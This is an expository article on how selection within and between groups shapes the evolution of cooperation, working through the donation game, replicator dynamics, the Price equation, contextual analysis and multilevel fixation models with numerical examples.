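# Selection within groups and between groups in the evolution of cooperation

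## The conflict between individual and group advantage

Cooperation, in evolutionary biology, is behaviour that benefits others at some loss to the individual. It occurs at every scale of life, among genes in a genome, cells in a body, ants in a colony and people in a state. Natural selection makes cooperation hard to explain. A defector, which takes the benefits without helping others, should leave more offspring than the cooperators around it, so its descendants should eventually replace theirs.

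One explanation for the evolution of cooperation, which biologists have debated since Darwin, is that groups compete as well as individuals. Defectors do better than cooperators within every group, but groups with many cooperators do better than groups with few. Within-group selection is change in a group's composition because some members reproduce more than others. Between-group selection is change in the whole population because some groups grow, multiply or replace others more than the rest do. Biologists call it multilevel selection when both act at the same time.

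The group can be as small as a single organism. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) describes a mutation in the mould *Aspergillus* that affects hereditary particles outside the cell nucleus. In a mould that carries both kinds of particle, the mutant ones multiply at the expense of the normal ones, but a mould with only mutant particles dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, selection among moulds favours the normal type, and the mixture persists.

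The usual tool for analysing such conflicts is evolutionary game theory. Classical game theory deals with a rational player who chooses the option with the best payoff. As the survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) explains, the evolutionary version deals with whole populations in which each member has a fixed way of behaving, called a strategy. Strategies with high payoffs spread. Since an individual's payoff depends on what the others do, the mix of strategies determines the payoffs, which then change the mix. The theory does not require individuals to reason, so it applies to bacteria as well as to people.

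### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators each get R, the reward, and two defectors each get P, the punishment. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S.

Because T > R and P > S, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. But two players who both defect earn less than two who both cooperate, because R > P.

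The donation game is the simplest prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector gives nothing and pays nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator's payoff | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| Defector's payoff | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

A player who switches from cooperation to defection gains 1 whether the other player cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (0 instead of −1). Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, call this property "equal gains from switching". In the general prisoner's dilemma, the two gains can differ, so the temptation to defect can grow or shrink as cooperators become more common. The donation game leaves out this variation, which makes its algebra very simple.

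### Payoffs in a group

Suppose a fraction x of the members of a large group cooperate, and each member plays against all the others, or equivalently against partners drawn at random. A fraction x of anyone's partners are then cooperators. A cooperator's average payoff is x(b − c) + (1 − x)(−c), which simplifies to bx − c. A defector's is xb + (1 − x)·0, or bx. Both receive an average of bx from cooperators, but only the cooperator loses c.

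The collective payoff, G(x), is the average over all members. Weighting each type by its share gives

G(x) = x(bx − c) + (1 − x)bx = (b − c)x.

For b = 3 and c = 1:

| Fraction of cooperators, x | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Collective payoff, G(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

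(At x = 0 the cooperator's payoff is what a lone newcomer would earn, and likewise for the defector at x = 1.)

In each row, the defector earns exactly 1 more than the cooperator. Both types earn more as x rises, so an all-cooperator group averages 2 and an all-defector group 0. A cooperator can therefore earn more than a defector in a different row. For example, a cooperator in the group with 75 per cent cooperators earns 1.25, while a defector in the group with 25 per cent earns only 0.75. Whether cooperators do worse than defectors thus depends on which individuals are compared, and any argument for between-group selection has to start from this.

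The constant gap of 1 holds for large groups. In a small group, defectors have a larger advantage because a cooperator cannot be its own partner, so it has one fewer cooperator to interact with than a defector does. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the exact payoffs for a group of N members, i of them cooperators. A cooperator gets b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c and a defector gets bi/(N − 1), which is c + b/(N − 1) more. With b = 3 and c = 1, the gap is 2 in a group of four and about 1.03 in a group of a hundred. The group's average payoff is still (b − c) times the fraction of cooperators, whatever the group's size.

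In the donation game, more cooperation always raises a group's average payoff, but this is not true of every prisoner's dilemma. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (Cooney, 2019) shows that if T + S exceeds 2R, so that a mixed pair earns more in total than two cooperators, the average payoff peaks at some mixture of the two types. In this example T + S is 2 and 2R is 4, so the average payoff is highest when everybody cooperates.

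### Why cooperators disappear from a single group

To get from payoffs to evolution one needs a rule for how strategies spread. The most common is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced. Its assumption is that the share of a strategy grows, per head, at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff minus the group's average payoff. For cooperators the difference is

cooperator payoff − [x · cooperator payoff + (1 − x) · defector payoff] = (1 − x)(cooperator payoff − defector payoff).

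Multiplying by the cooperators' present share, x, gives the equation for two strategies:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(cooperator payoff − defector payoff).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when the group is all of one type, since there is then nothing to select, and largest when the group is evenly split. The last factor sets the direction. In the donation game it is (bx − c) − bx = −c, so

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

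This is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so the proportion of cooperators falls towards 0 from any mixed starting point. An all-cooperator group stays as it is only until mutation or migration introduces a defector.

In the equation's exact solution, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, in every 1/c units of time. With c = 1, a group that starts with 90 per cent cooperators is down to 50 per cent after 2.2 units and to 10 per cent after 4.4. Selection thus lowers the group's average payoff from 1.8 to 1 and then to 0.2. Nowak points out that Fisher's fundamental theorem, by which selection raises average fitness, does not apply here because it assumes constant fitnesses, whereas in this model an individual's fitness depends on how many others cooperate.

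The benefit b cancels out of the equation because defectors receive as much of it as cooperators in the same group. In a large, well-mixed group, only the cost affects how fast cooperators die out, so the speed would be the same whether the benefit were 3 or 300. The size of the benefit can matter only if something makes its distribution uneven, such as cooperators meeting each other more often than they would by chance, or competition between whole groups.

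The equation treats the group as infinitely large and so leaves out chance. In a small group, a run of random births and deaths can occasionally raise the share of cooperators to 100 per cent, although on average their share still falls.

### Offspring or imitation

So far "payoff" has meant reproductive success, measured in offspring that inherit the parent's strategy. It can also mean success that other people notice and copy, which spreads the strategy. Taylor and Nowak call this cultural reproduction.

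Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof that the same equation describes both processes. In his model, every individual plays one game with a random partner. Then a randomly chosen individual compares its earnings with those of another randomly chosen individual. If the other has earned more, the first copies its strategy with a probability equal to the difference in earnings divided by the largest difference possible in the game. Otherwise, it keeps its own strategy. As the population grows, the average effect of many such comparisons approaches the replicator equation, apart from a constant that sets the speed.

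In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the largest possible payoff difference is 4, between a defector who met a cooperator (3) and a cooperator who met a defector (−1). If that cooperator compares itself with that defector, it is certain to switch. Defectors sometimes switch too. A defector who met another defector and earned 0 has probability 2/4 of imitating a cooperator who met another cooperator and earned 2. Across all cases, more players switch to defection than to cooperation for every x between 0 and 1, and dx/dt = −x(1 − x)/4, which is the earlier equation at a quarter of the speed.

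Fontanari shows that the equivalence fails if the probability of copying is not proportional to the payoff difference, as with the popular Fermi rule, under which people sometimes imitate those who are worse off. For a single group in a prisoner's dilemma, the path and timing may then differ from the replicator equation's, but the end point is the same. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that a strategy whose average payoff is always lower than another's dies out under any imitation rule that makes the better-performing of two strategies grow faster.

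### Hawk-dove and stag hunt

Not every social dilemma ends in universal defection. Two other games keep R above P, so an all-cooperator group still does better than an all-defector group, but they rank the remaining payoffs differently. Changing a single payoff in the running example can produce either game.

- **Hawk-dove** (T > R > S > P; raise S from −1 to 1): the rarer type has the advantage, and selection inside a single group leads to a stable mixture, here half cooperators and half defectors.
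- **Stag hunt** (R > T > P > S; lower T from 3 to 1): the commoner type has the advantage, and selection inside a single group leads to all cooperators or all defectors, depending here on whether the group starts above or below one half.

Within-group selection alone preserves some cooperation in the hawk-dove game and can preserve full cooperation in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, cooperators persist only if something other than within-group selection favors them.

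### What selection between groups requires

A high average helps cooperative groups spread only if some process turns it into more groups of that kind. The values G(1) = 2 and G(0) = 0 therefore do not by themselves imply that cooperative groups will spread.

Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument for natural selection to three principles: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. These principles are not specific to organisms. If "individual" is replaced with "population", they describe how one population comes to make up a larger part of the species.

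In the donation game, one group can outgrow another only if they differ in their fraction of cooperators, x. Suppose half of all individuals cooperate. If every group has x = 0.5, every group has an average payoff of 1 and none can outgrow another. If half the groups contain only cooperators and the other half only defectors, the population has the same number of cooperators, but the average payoff is 2 in the cooperator groups and 0 in the defector groups.

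The difference must also affect how groups grow or replace each other. If each group left one successor on its own patch of ground however well its members fared, a higher collective payoff would cause no selection between groups. Theorists have modelled this effect in several ways. In a model that Nowak describes, groups with more cooperators grow faster and split in two more often, and each split eliminates another group. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* presents a recent two-level model in which groups with more cooperators are instead more likely to survive. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, also allow one group to copy the composition of another, the group-level counterpart of imitation. These processes need not involve fighting, or even scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of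 bacteria in a broth with food to spare, where selection occurs because one strain divides faster and so increases its share.

Finally, new groups must resemble the groups they come from. A group with 90 per cent cooperators passes on its composition if it splits into two groups that each have roughly 90 per cent cooperators. If the young of all groups mixed and then settled at random, the same group might leave more young than others, but no new group would inherit its composition. As with individuals, inheritance can be genetic or cultural. For example, a new village can keep the customs of the village its founders left, whatever genes they carry.

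Groups can evolve by selection under these conditions, but this does not establish that real groups do so to any important extent. Lewontin complained in 1970 that biologists had accepted selection above the individual level with almost no direct evidence.

Within-group selection also undermines the conditions for selection between groups. It pushes every mixed group towards x = 0, which makes groups more alike and reduces the resemblance between parent and daughter groups. An exact copy of the group with 90 per cent cooperators, for example, is half defectors after 2.2 units of time. Cooperative groups therefore have to multiply fast enough to offset the spread of defectors within them, and Cooney and colleagues derive an exact threshold for how strong the competition between groups must be.

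## Separating selection within groups from selection between groups

Cooperators can decline as a share of every group and still become more common in the whole population. Suppose two groups have 100 individuals each, with 80 cooperators in group A and 20 in group B, so that half the population cooperates. Each individual's fitness, the number of offspring it leaves, is 1 plus its payoff in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Offspring inherit their parent's strategy, and the parents die.

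| | Group A | Group B | Whole population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperators among the parents | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.04 |
| Offspring per defector | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 192 of 260 (73.8%) | 12 of 140 (8.6%) | 204 of 400 (51%) |

In each group a defector leaves one more offspring than a cooperator, so the share of cooperators falls. But over the whole population, the average cooperator leaves more offspring than the average defector. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every part of a population reverses when the parts are combined. It happens here because four-fifths of the cooperators live in group A, where everybody receives a lot of help, and four-fifths of the defectors live in group B, where nobody does. Chuang and colleagues produced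 the same effect with live bacteria in 2009.

(The table uses the large-group payoffs. With the exact payoffs for groups of a hundred, cooperators rise to 50.8 per cent instead of 51.)

### The Price equation

Group A grew from 50 to 65 per cent of the population. If neither group's composition had changed, this growth would have raised the overall share of cooperators to 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 20 = 59 per cent, a gain of 9 points. But the share of cooperators fell within the groups, which reduced the gain by 8 points and left the overall share at 51 per cent.

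George Price, a chemist and science journalist who later took up evolutionary theory in London, found the general formula for this bookkeeping and published its extension to groups in 1972. Applied to cooperators in groups, the Price equation is

w̄ Δx̄ = Cov(wᵢ, xᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δxᵢ).

- xᵢ is the fraction of cooperators in group i, and x̄ is the fraction in the whole population.
- Δ stands for the change from parents to offspring, so Δxᵢ is the change inside group i and Δx̄ the change in the whole population.
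- wᵢ is the fitness of group i, here the average number of offspring per member, and w̄ is the average for the whole population.
- Cov is the covariance. For each group, take the amount by which its fitness exceeds the population average and multiply it by the amount by which its fraction of cooperators does. The covariance is the average of these products. It is positive if groups with more cooperators tend to leave more offspring.
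- E is the average over all groups.

The covariance measures between-group selection, and the average E(wᵢ Δxᵢ) measures within-group selection, as Steven Frank explains in *The Price equation program* (2018). If the groups differ in size, each group must be weighted by its number of members in both terms, or the terms will not add up to the total. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) uses this weighting to analyse simulated communities in which rules about harvesting, boundaries and monitoring spread, rather than genes.

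In the example, group A has a fitness of 2.6 and group B has a fitness of 1.4, so the average is 2. Group A is 0.6 above the average in fitness and 0.3 above it in its fraction of cooperators, and group B is below by the same amounts. Multiplying the two deviations gives 0.18 for each group, so the between-group term is 0.18. Within the groups, wᵢ Δxᵢ is 2.6 × (−0.0615) for group A and 1.4 × (−0.114) for group B. Both equal about −0.16, so the within-group term is −0.16. The two terms sum to 0.02, and dividing by the mean fitness of 2 gives the rise of 0.01, or one percentage point.

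*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank 2012) shows that one can treat each group as a population of its own and apply the equation again within it. This splits the change within a group into selection among its members and any change between parent and offspring, such as mutation. Applying the equation once more within each individual separates selection among individuals from selection among the genes within each individual. Frank traces essentially all modern work on multilevel selection to this repeated use of the equation, which Price introduced and the biologist W. D. Hamilton developed.

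The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of any population. Critics have therefore called it empty, and van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's advice that you win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that this is exactly what a child learning football needs to know, and that the equation likewise defines selection rather than predicting its outcome. It can split up a change that has already happened or one that a model predicts, but the data or the model must come from elsewhere. The donation game is such a model, and putting its payoffs into the equation gives a usable condition.

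### How different the groups have to be

The between-group term depends on the covariance between a group's fitness and xᵢ. A group's fitness is 1 plus its collective payoff, or wᵢ = 1 + (b − c)xᵢ, so this covariance is (b − c) times the variance of xᵢ. That variance, the between-group variance V_B, measures how far the groups differ from each other.

In any group, a cooperator leaves c fewer offspring than a defector, so wᵢ Δxᵢ = −c xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). With cooperators scored as 1 and defectors as 0, xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is the variance among the members of group i. The within-group term is therefore −cV_W, where V_W is the average variance within groups.

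The two variances add up to the total variance among individuals, V = x̄(1 − x̄). Hence

w̄ Δx̄ = (b − c)V_B − cV_W = bV_B − c(V_B + V_W) = bV_B − cV.

Cooperators increase if this is positive, that is, if

b × (V_B / V) > c.

Cooperators increase overall only if the benefit times the between-group share of the total variance exceeds the cost. In the example, V_B is 0.09 and V is 0.25, so the share is 0.36. Multiplying this by the benefit of 3 gives 1.08, just above the cost of 1. If the groups had started with 75 and 25 per cent cooperators, the share would have been 0.25 and the product 0.75, and cooperators would have declined overall.

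For a given overall fraction of cooperators, the total variance is fixed, so increasing the variance between groups reduces the variance within them. Grouping similar individuals together therefore helps cooperators both by strengthening between-group selection and, as *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* points out, by making groups more uniform, which weakens within-group selection. If every group contains only one type, the between-group share of the variance is 1 and cooperators increase whenever b exceeds c.

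Macdonald (2015), in *The Price Equation*, reaches the same condition differently. He measures how well an individual's type predicts the average type of its group. This measure, which kin selection theorists call relatedness, equals the between-group share of the variance.

### What happens if the groups stay apart

The Price equation covers one generation at a time. If groups A and B in the example never mix, and each keeps all its own offspring, the next generations look like this:

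| Generation | Group A | Group B | Cooperators overall | b × (V_B / V) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% of 100 | 20% of 100 | 50% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 73.8% of 260 | 8.6% of 140 | 51% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 66.0% of 644 | 1.9% of 164 | 53% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 56.4% of 1,495 | 0.1% of 170 | 51% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 44.8% of 3,180 | 0.0% of 171 | 43% | 0.12 |

The overall share of cooperators rises for two generations and then falls. The growth in numbers does not affect this, since shrinking both groups by the same factor would leave every percentage unchanged. By generation 4, group A contains 95 per cent of all individuals and can gain little more by outcompeting the other group. The overall share of cooperators therefore follows the share inside group A, which has been falling from the start. In the last column, the product falls below the cost of 1 because there is little variance between groups once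 most of the population is in one of them.

Cooperators keep gaining only if something restores the differences between groups. New groups may replace old ones, or the members of all groups may scatter and form new groups. Suppose the population in generation 1, which is 51 per cent cooperators, disperses and settles in groups that again have a between-group share of 0.36. The condition still holds, and cooperators rise to 52 per cent in the next generation. If this happens every generation, they slowly take over. But it isn't obvious why the new groups should differ that much.

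### Trait groups

Many organisms scatter and regroup in every generation. David Sloan Wilson's zoology thesis, *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976), built around a short article of 1975, made this the basis of a new kind of model. Wilson noted that most plants and animals travel widely only in one brief stage of life. A caterpillar spends its time on one or a few plants, while the butterfly it becomes crosses whole fields. The butterfly's range determines who can mate with whom, but much of the eating, competing and being eaten happens while the insects are caterpillars, in small groups on a plant. Wilson called such a group a trait group, meaning the set of individuals within which a given trait affects fitness.

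Wilson's example is a warning call. Within each trait group, callers are more likely than non-callers to be killed by a predator. But groups with many callers lose fewer members, so callers can survive at a higher rate than non-callers across all groups combined. The survivors then leave, reproduce, and settle into new groups. Wilson stressed that the callers' overall gain "would mean nothing" if the groups stayed isolated, since callers would then soon die out.

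In earlier models, groups were fixed in space, and an altruistic trait could take over a group only by chance. This required very small groups with little migration between them. Groups without the trait also had to go extinct often enough for altruists to recolonise their sites. Biologists generally thought these conditions were rare. Wilson's model requires only that groups differ in composition when they form, without any chance takeovers or extinctions.

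### Why random groups are not different enough

Groups differ somewhat by chance alone. If individuals settle at random in groups of N, the between-group share of the variance averages 1/N. For groups of 100 this is 0.01, and 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 is far below the cost of 1. In a population that is half cooperators, the fraction of cooperators in a random group of 100 typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points, whereas groups A and B each differ from it by 30.

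The large-group payoffs are very inaccurate for a pair, because a cooperator cannot be its own partner. With N = 2 the share is one half, and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 would wrongly appear to be enough. Hamilton's 1975 paper, *Innate Social Aptitudes of Man*, accounts for this. In his model, each altruist gives up k units of fitness to add K units to the joint fitness of the other members of its group, so k and K are the c and b of the donation game. Khan's guide to the paper, also titled *Innate social aptitudes of man*, works through the algebra using the Price equation. In randomly formed groups of any size, the total is −k x̄(1 − x̄). The benefit K drops out, as b does in a single well-mixed group, because altruists and non-altruists alike have companions drawn at random from the population.

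Hamilton found that altruists can increase only if members of a group resemble each other more than random individuals do. The correlation between two group members has to exceed k/K, which is one third for b = 3 and c = 1. Relatives who live together would produce such a correlation, but Hamilton wrote that kinship is "just one way" of getting it (reprinted in *Hamilton on group/kin selection*, 2011).

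*Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022), an essay by Wilson from ProSocial World, quotes Hamilton's recollection that before he met Price he thought group selection "so ill-defined, so woolly in the uses made by its proponents" that biologists could do without it. Price's equation changed his mind about the concept, but the result for random groups shows that he still considered its conditions demanding.

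Wilson's model gives the same answer for traits that carry an absolute cost, but it also shows that other traits can spread in random groups despite a disadvantage inside each group. For example, a trait that adds 0.1 to its bearer's fitness and 0.3 to that of every other group member helps the others more than the bearer, but it spreads in random groups because its bearers are better off than they would be without it. Biologists call this weak altruism. In strong altruism, which includes cooperation in the donation game, the altruist ends up with less than if it had not acted.

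Wilson also described how groups can differ by more than chance without kin recognition. Suppose insect mothers choose plants at random and each lays many eggs, and the larvae on each plant mix freely. Two mothers with 50 eggs each produce a group of 100 larvae, but the group's composition depends on two random draws rather than 100. The between-group share of the variance is therefore one half rather than one hundredth, which is enough for cooperators to increase when b = 3 and c = 1. With five mothers laying 20 eggs each, the share is one fifth, and cooperators decline.

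Santos and Szathmáry (2008), in *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism*, simulated the random case with 240 individuals in groups of four, with k = 0.1 and K = 0.2. They introduced an altruistic gene more than 250,000 times, and it died out every time. They then placed the gene among others that raised a group's output when the group contained several variants of them. Now the altruistic gene sometimes persisted, and on rare occasions took over, but only because it happened to sit on a chromosome next to variants that selection was preserving. With 64 such genes and a moderate rate of recombination (the reshuffling of genes between chromosomes), it took over in about 6 of every 10,000 attempts. This is an exception to Hamilton's result, but it does not depend on what altruism does for the group, and the altruistic gene still lowered its bearers' fitness.

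### When the groups do nothing

The between-group term has a weakness. It can be positive even if group membership has no effect on anyone's fitness.

The same two groups could differ in cold tolerance instead of cooperation. A tolerant individual leaves two offspring and an intolerant one leaves one, whichever group it lives in. With 80 tolerant members, group A has an average fitness of 1.8, against 1.2 for group B. The covariance between group fitness and group composition is 0.09, and the within-group term is 0.16. The Price equation therefore assigns 36 per cent of the change to selection between groups, even though the same individuals would produce just as many tolerant offspring if they were scattered over the landscape. Group A has higher average fitness only because it contains more tolerant individuals, which would do equally well anywhere.

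Contextual analysis, which Heisler and Damuth introduced to evolutionary biology in 1987, is meant to avoid this. It uses regression, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant. One fits the equation

w = a + β₁z + β₂x

to all individuals in the population. Here w is an individual's fitness, z is its own type (1 for a cooperator, 0 for a defector), x is the fraction of cooperators in its group, and a is a constant. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of an individual's own type in a given group, and β₂ is the effect of the group on an individual of a given type. If β₂ is zero, there is no group selection. The total selection is β₁V + β₂V_B.

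For cold tolerance, β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 0, so all selection is individual. For the donation game, β₁ is −1, the cost, and β₂ is 3, the benefit. The group part is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27 and the individual part is −0.25. The Price equation gave 0.18 and −0.16. Both pairs add up to 0.02, but the Price equation subtracts cooperators' costs from their group's success, whereas contextual analysis counts all of those costs in the individual part.

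Field biologists like the method because they can apply it to measurements without knowing the payoffs. *Plant cooperation* recommends it for helping behaviour in plants, where β₁ estimates how much the helper loses by helping and β₂ how much the others gain. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* used it instead of the Price equation to study aggressive mating, regressing each male's fitness on his own aggression and on the average aggression of the males around him. The group measure can be something other than an average. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, which draws on 19 years of data, used features of each group's whole network of social ties.

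But contextual analysis also handles one case badly. If each group's patch in the donation game has room for exactly 100 offspring, both groups end up with 100 however much their members earn. Biologists call this soft selection. When offspring numbers are scaled down to fit, a cooperator leaves 0.92 offspring in group A and 0.43 in group B, and a defector leaves 1.31 and 1.14. The overall share of cooperators falls to 41 per cent. The Price equation gives a between-group term of zero, as it should, because neither group grows relative to the other. In the regression, however, β₂ is about 0.55, because both types leave more offspring in group A than in group B. The two groups can still have equal totals because group A has more cooperators, the type that leaves fewer offspring. Contextual analysis therefore finds group selection in favour of cooperation even though no group can outgrow or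 replace another.

| | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donation game | 0.18 | −0.16 | 0.27 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| Cold tolerance | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Donation game, soft selection | 0 | −0.088 | 0.049 | −0.137 | −0.088 |

Gardner objects to contextual analysis on principle. He argues that it explains the fitness of individuals and treats the group as part of their surroundings, whereas group selection in the traditional sense is about the fitness of groups. The soft-selection case supports him if group selection means that some groups leave more descendants than others. The cold-tolerance case counts against the Price equation only if group selection also requires that living in the group affects an individual's fitness.

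Frank thinks it is a mistake to treat the Price equation and contextual analysis as rivals, since putting a regression for fitness into the Price equation gives contextual analysis. The algebra is right and explains why the totals always agree, but it doesn't settle which split describes the causes. According to *Beyond formal equivalence*, that depends on the process that produced the fitness differences, which cannot be determined from the form of the equation. In the case of cold tolerance, one would have to move individuals from one group to the other and see whether they left more offspring there.

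## Groups that grow, split and replace one another

The Price equation measures selection between groups but takes the differences between them as given. Finding out where those differences come from, and whether they last, requires a model of births, deaths and splits, such as the one in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006). This model has no rule that rewards cooperative groups, but selection between groups still arises because members of cooperative groups have more offspring.

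### How growth becomes group reproduction

The population consists of m groups with at most n members each. Everybody plays the donation game with the other members of their group, and an individual's fitness rises with its payoff. The model repeats these steps:

1. One individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness. The offspring has its parent's strategy and joins its parent's group.
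2. If the group still has no more than n members, nothing else happens.
3. If the group has outgrown n, it usually loses one member at random.
4. Occasionally, with a small probability q, it splits instead. Its members scatter at random over two daughter groups, and a random group dies out to make room.

Suppose fitness is 1 plus the payoff, with b = 3 and c = 1. Members of an all-cooperator group then have a fitness of 3, and members of an all-defector group have a fitness of 1, so when both groups are full, the cooperator group has three times as many births. Each birth in a full group splits it with the same probability q, so the cooperator group also splits three times as often. Some of the extra births therefore lead to new groups, whereas under soft selection they would all be lost. Since both kinds of group are equally likely to die out, all-cooperator groups tend to multiply.

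### Fixation

In a finite population without mutation, one type eventually replaces the other, even if only by chance. Biologists call this fixation. Traulsen and Nowak calculated the probability that the descendants of a single cooperator take over a population of defectors. If strategies had no effect on fitness, each of the nm individuals would have the same probability, 1/(nm), of being the ancestor of the whole later population. Traulsen and Nowak say that selection favours cooperation if the cooperator's probability is higher than 1/(nm).

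The calculation assumes that splits are very rare. A mixed group then almost always becomes all cooperators or all defectors before it splits. (With weak selection this can take around n² births.) The lone cooperator's descendants must therefore take over their own group first, against within-group selection. The resulting all-cooperator group must then replace m − 1 all-defector groups, with between-group selection on its side. If w is the small weight of the game in an individual's fitness, the probabilities of these two steps are approximately

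(1/n) × [1 − (w/2)(c(n − 1) + b)]

and

(1/m) × [1 + (w/2)(m − 1)(b − c)].

The term c(n − 1) + b is the defectors' advantage in a small group, c + b/(n − 1), multiplied by the n − 1 members that have to be replaced. Likewise, (m − 1)(b − c) is the advantage of an all-cooperator group multiplied by the number of groups it has to replace. The product of the two probabilities exceeds 1/(nm) if (m − 1)(b − c) is greater than c(n − 1) + b, which rearranges to

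b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).

With many groups this is about 1 + n/m, the form in which the rule is usually quoted.

The table applies this to the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01. The figures in brackets are the chances without selection.

| | 20 groups of 10 | 12 groups of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator takes over its group | 9.4% (10%) | 1.5% (2%) |
| Its group then takes over the population | 6.0% (5%) | 9.3% (8.3%) |
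| Both | 0.56% (0.50%) | 0.14% (0.17%) |
| Benefit-to-cost ratio required | 1.56 | 6 |

Selection favours cooperation in the population of small groups and opposes it in the population of large ones, although the game is the same. In a large group, the cooperator's descendants have to replace more defectors while selection is against them. With more groups, there are more replacements in which selection helps them. The rule requires only that cooperators do better than chance, and even in the favourable case more than 99 per cent of lone cooperators leave no descendants in the long run.

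As the number of groups grows, the required ratio of benefit to cost falls towards 1. This agrees with the Price equation condition, b × (V_B / V) > c, because if each group is uniform when groups compete, all the variance is between groups and V_B / V = 1.

### Migration

Traulsen and Nowak also let offspring occasionally move to another group. The condition becomes approximately

b/c > 1 + z + n/m,

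where z is the average number of migrants a group sends out before it splits. Migration hurts because its effects are lopsided. A defector that arrives in an all-cooperator group has a better than even chance, relative to a neutral newcomer, of taking it over, and a cooperator that arrives among defectors has a worse one.

With 20 groups of 10 and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, cooperation can withstand about 1.5 migrants per group lifetime, which is very few if groups live long. If a full group splits once in 1,000 births on average, and one newborn in 500 migrates, then z, the number of migrants per group lifetime, is 2 and selection opposes cooperation. Rare splits make the mathematics easier, but they also give defectors more time to enter groups.

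### When the two levels differ in strength

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, the same births drive selection within and between groups, so one number, w, sets the strength of both. In an appendix, Cooney and colleagues separate the two levels in a model with groups of fixed size. Within a group, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a random member. Much more rarely, a whole group reproduces and its copy replaces a random group. Payoffs affect individual births with strength w_I and group births with strength w_G, and W is the ratio w_G/w_I.

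Cooney and colleagues compare the fixation probability of one cooperator among defectors with that of one defector among cooperators. In the donation game, each of the n − 1 steps inside a group multiplies the ratio of these probabilities by e^(−w_I c), and each of the m − 1 steps between groups multiplies it by e^(w_G (b − c)). Their published condition for the cooperator to have the better chance reduces to

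b/c > 1 + (n − 1)/((m − 2)W).

With W = 1, 20 groups of 10 need a ratio of 1.5, and 12 groups of 50 need 5.9. The m − 2 seems to be a slip, since the product it comes from has m − 1 factors. With m − 1, the two figures are 1.47 and 5.45. (The m − 2 in Traulsen and Nowak's rule is correct. It arises because a cooperator there doesn't receive its own benefit.)

Stronger selection between groups can offset the effect of large group size on cooperation. With the corrected formula, at b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours cooperation in 12 groups of 50 once W exceeds about 2.2. The required W grows without bound as b falls towards c. There is a similar threshold in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large groups.

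Comparing two fixation probabilities can mislead when selection is strong. With w_I = w_G = 1 and 20 groups of 10, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of about 1 in 15,000, far below the 1 in 200 expected without selection. Selection still favours cooperation in the relative sense, because a lone defector is far less likely to take over a population of cooperators. In practice, a population of either type would stay that way for a very long time.

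### How a group splits

Whether groups split, copy themselves or die out affects how much variation selection can act on. *A dynamical model of two-level selection* (Simon, 2010) lets the rates at which groups split and die out depend on the state of the whole population. This is more flexible than Traulsen and Nowak's scheme, in which every group is equally likely to die out.

If a group of five cooperators and five defectors copies itself exactly, as in the model with separate selection strengths, the result is two groups with 50 per cent cooperators. If it instead splits at random into two groups of five, the daughter groups have 40 and 60 per cent cooperators about four times in five, and 20 and 80 per cent in most other cases. One random split in 126 separates the two types completely, but every split does so if individuals stay with others of their own type.

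Random splitting can therefore produce a group that is more cooperative than its parent, which exact copying cannot, but it does this well only in small groups. When a group of 100 with equal numbers of each type splits at random, the daughters' share of cooperators typically differs from the parent's by only 5 percentage points, compared with 17 for the group of ten. Large groups can create much variation in one step only through assorted splitting, in which similar members leave together.

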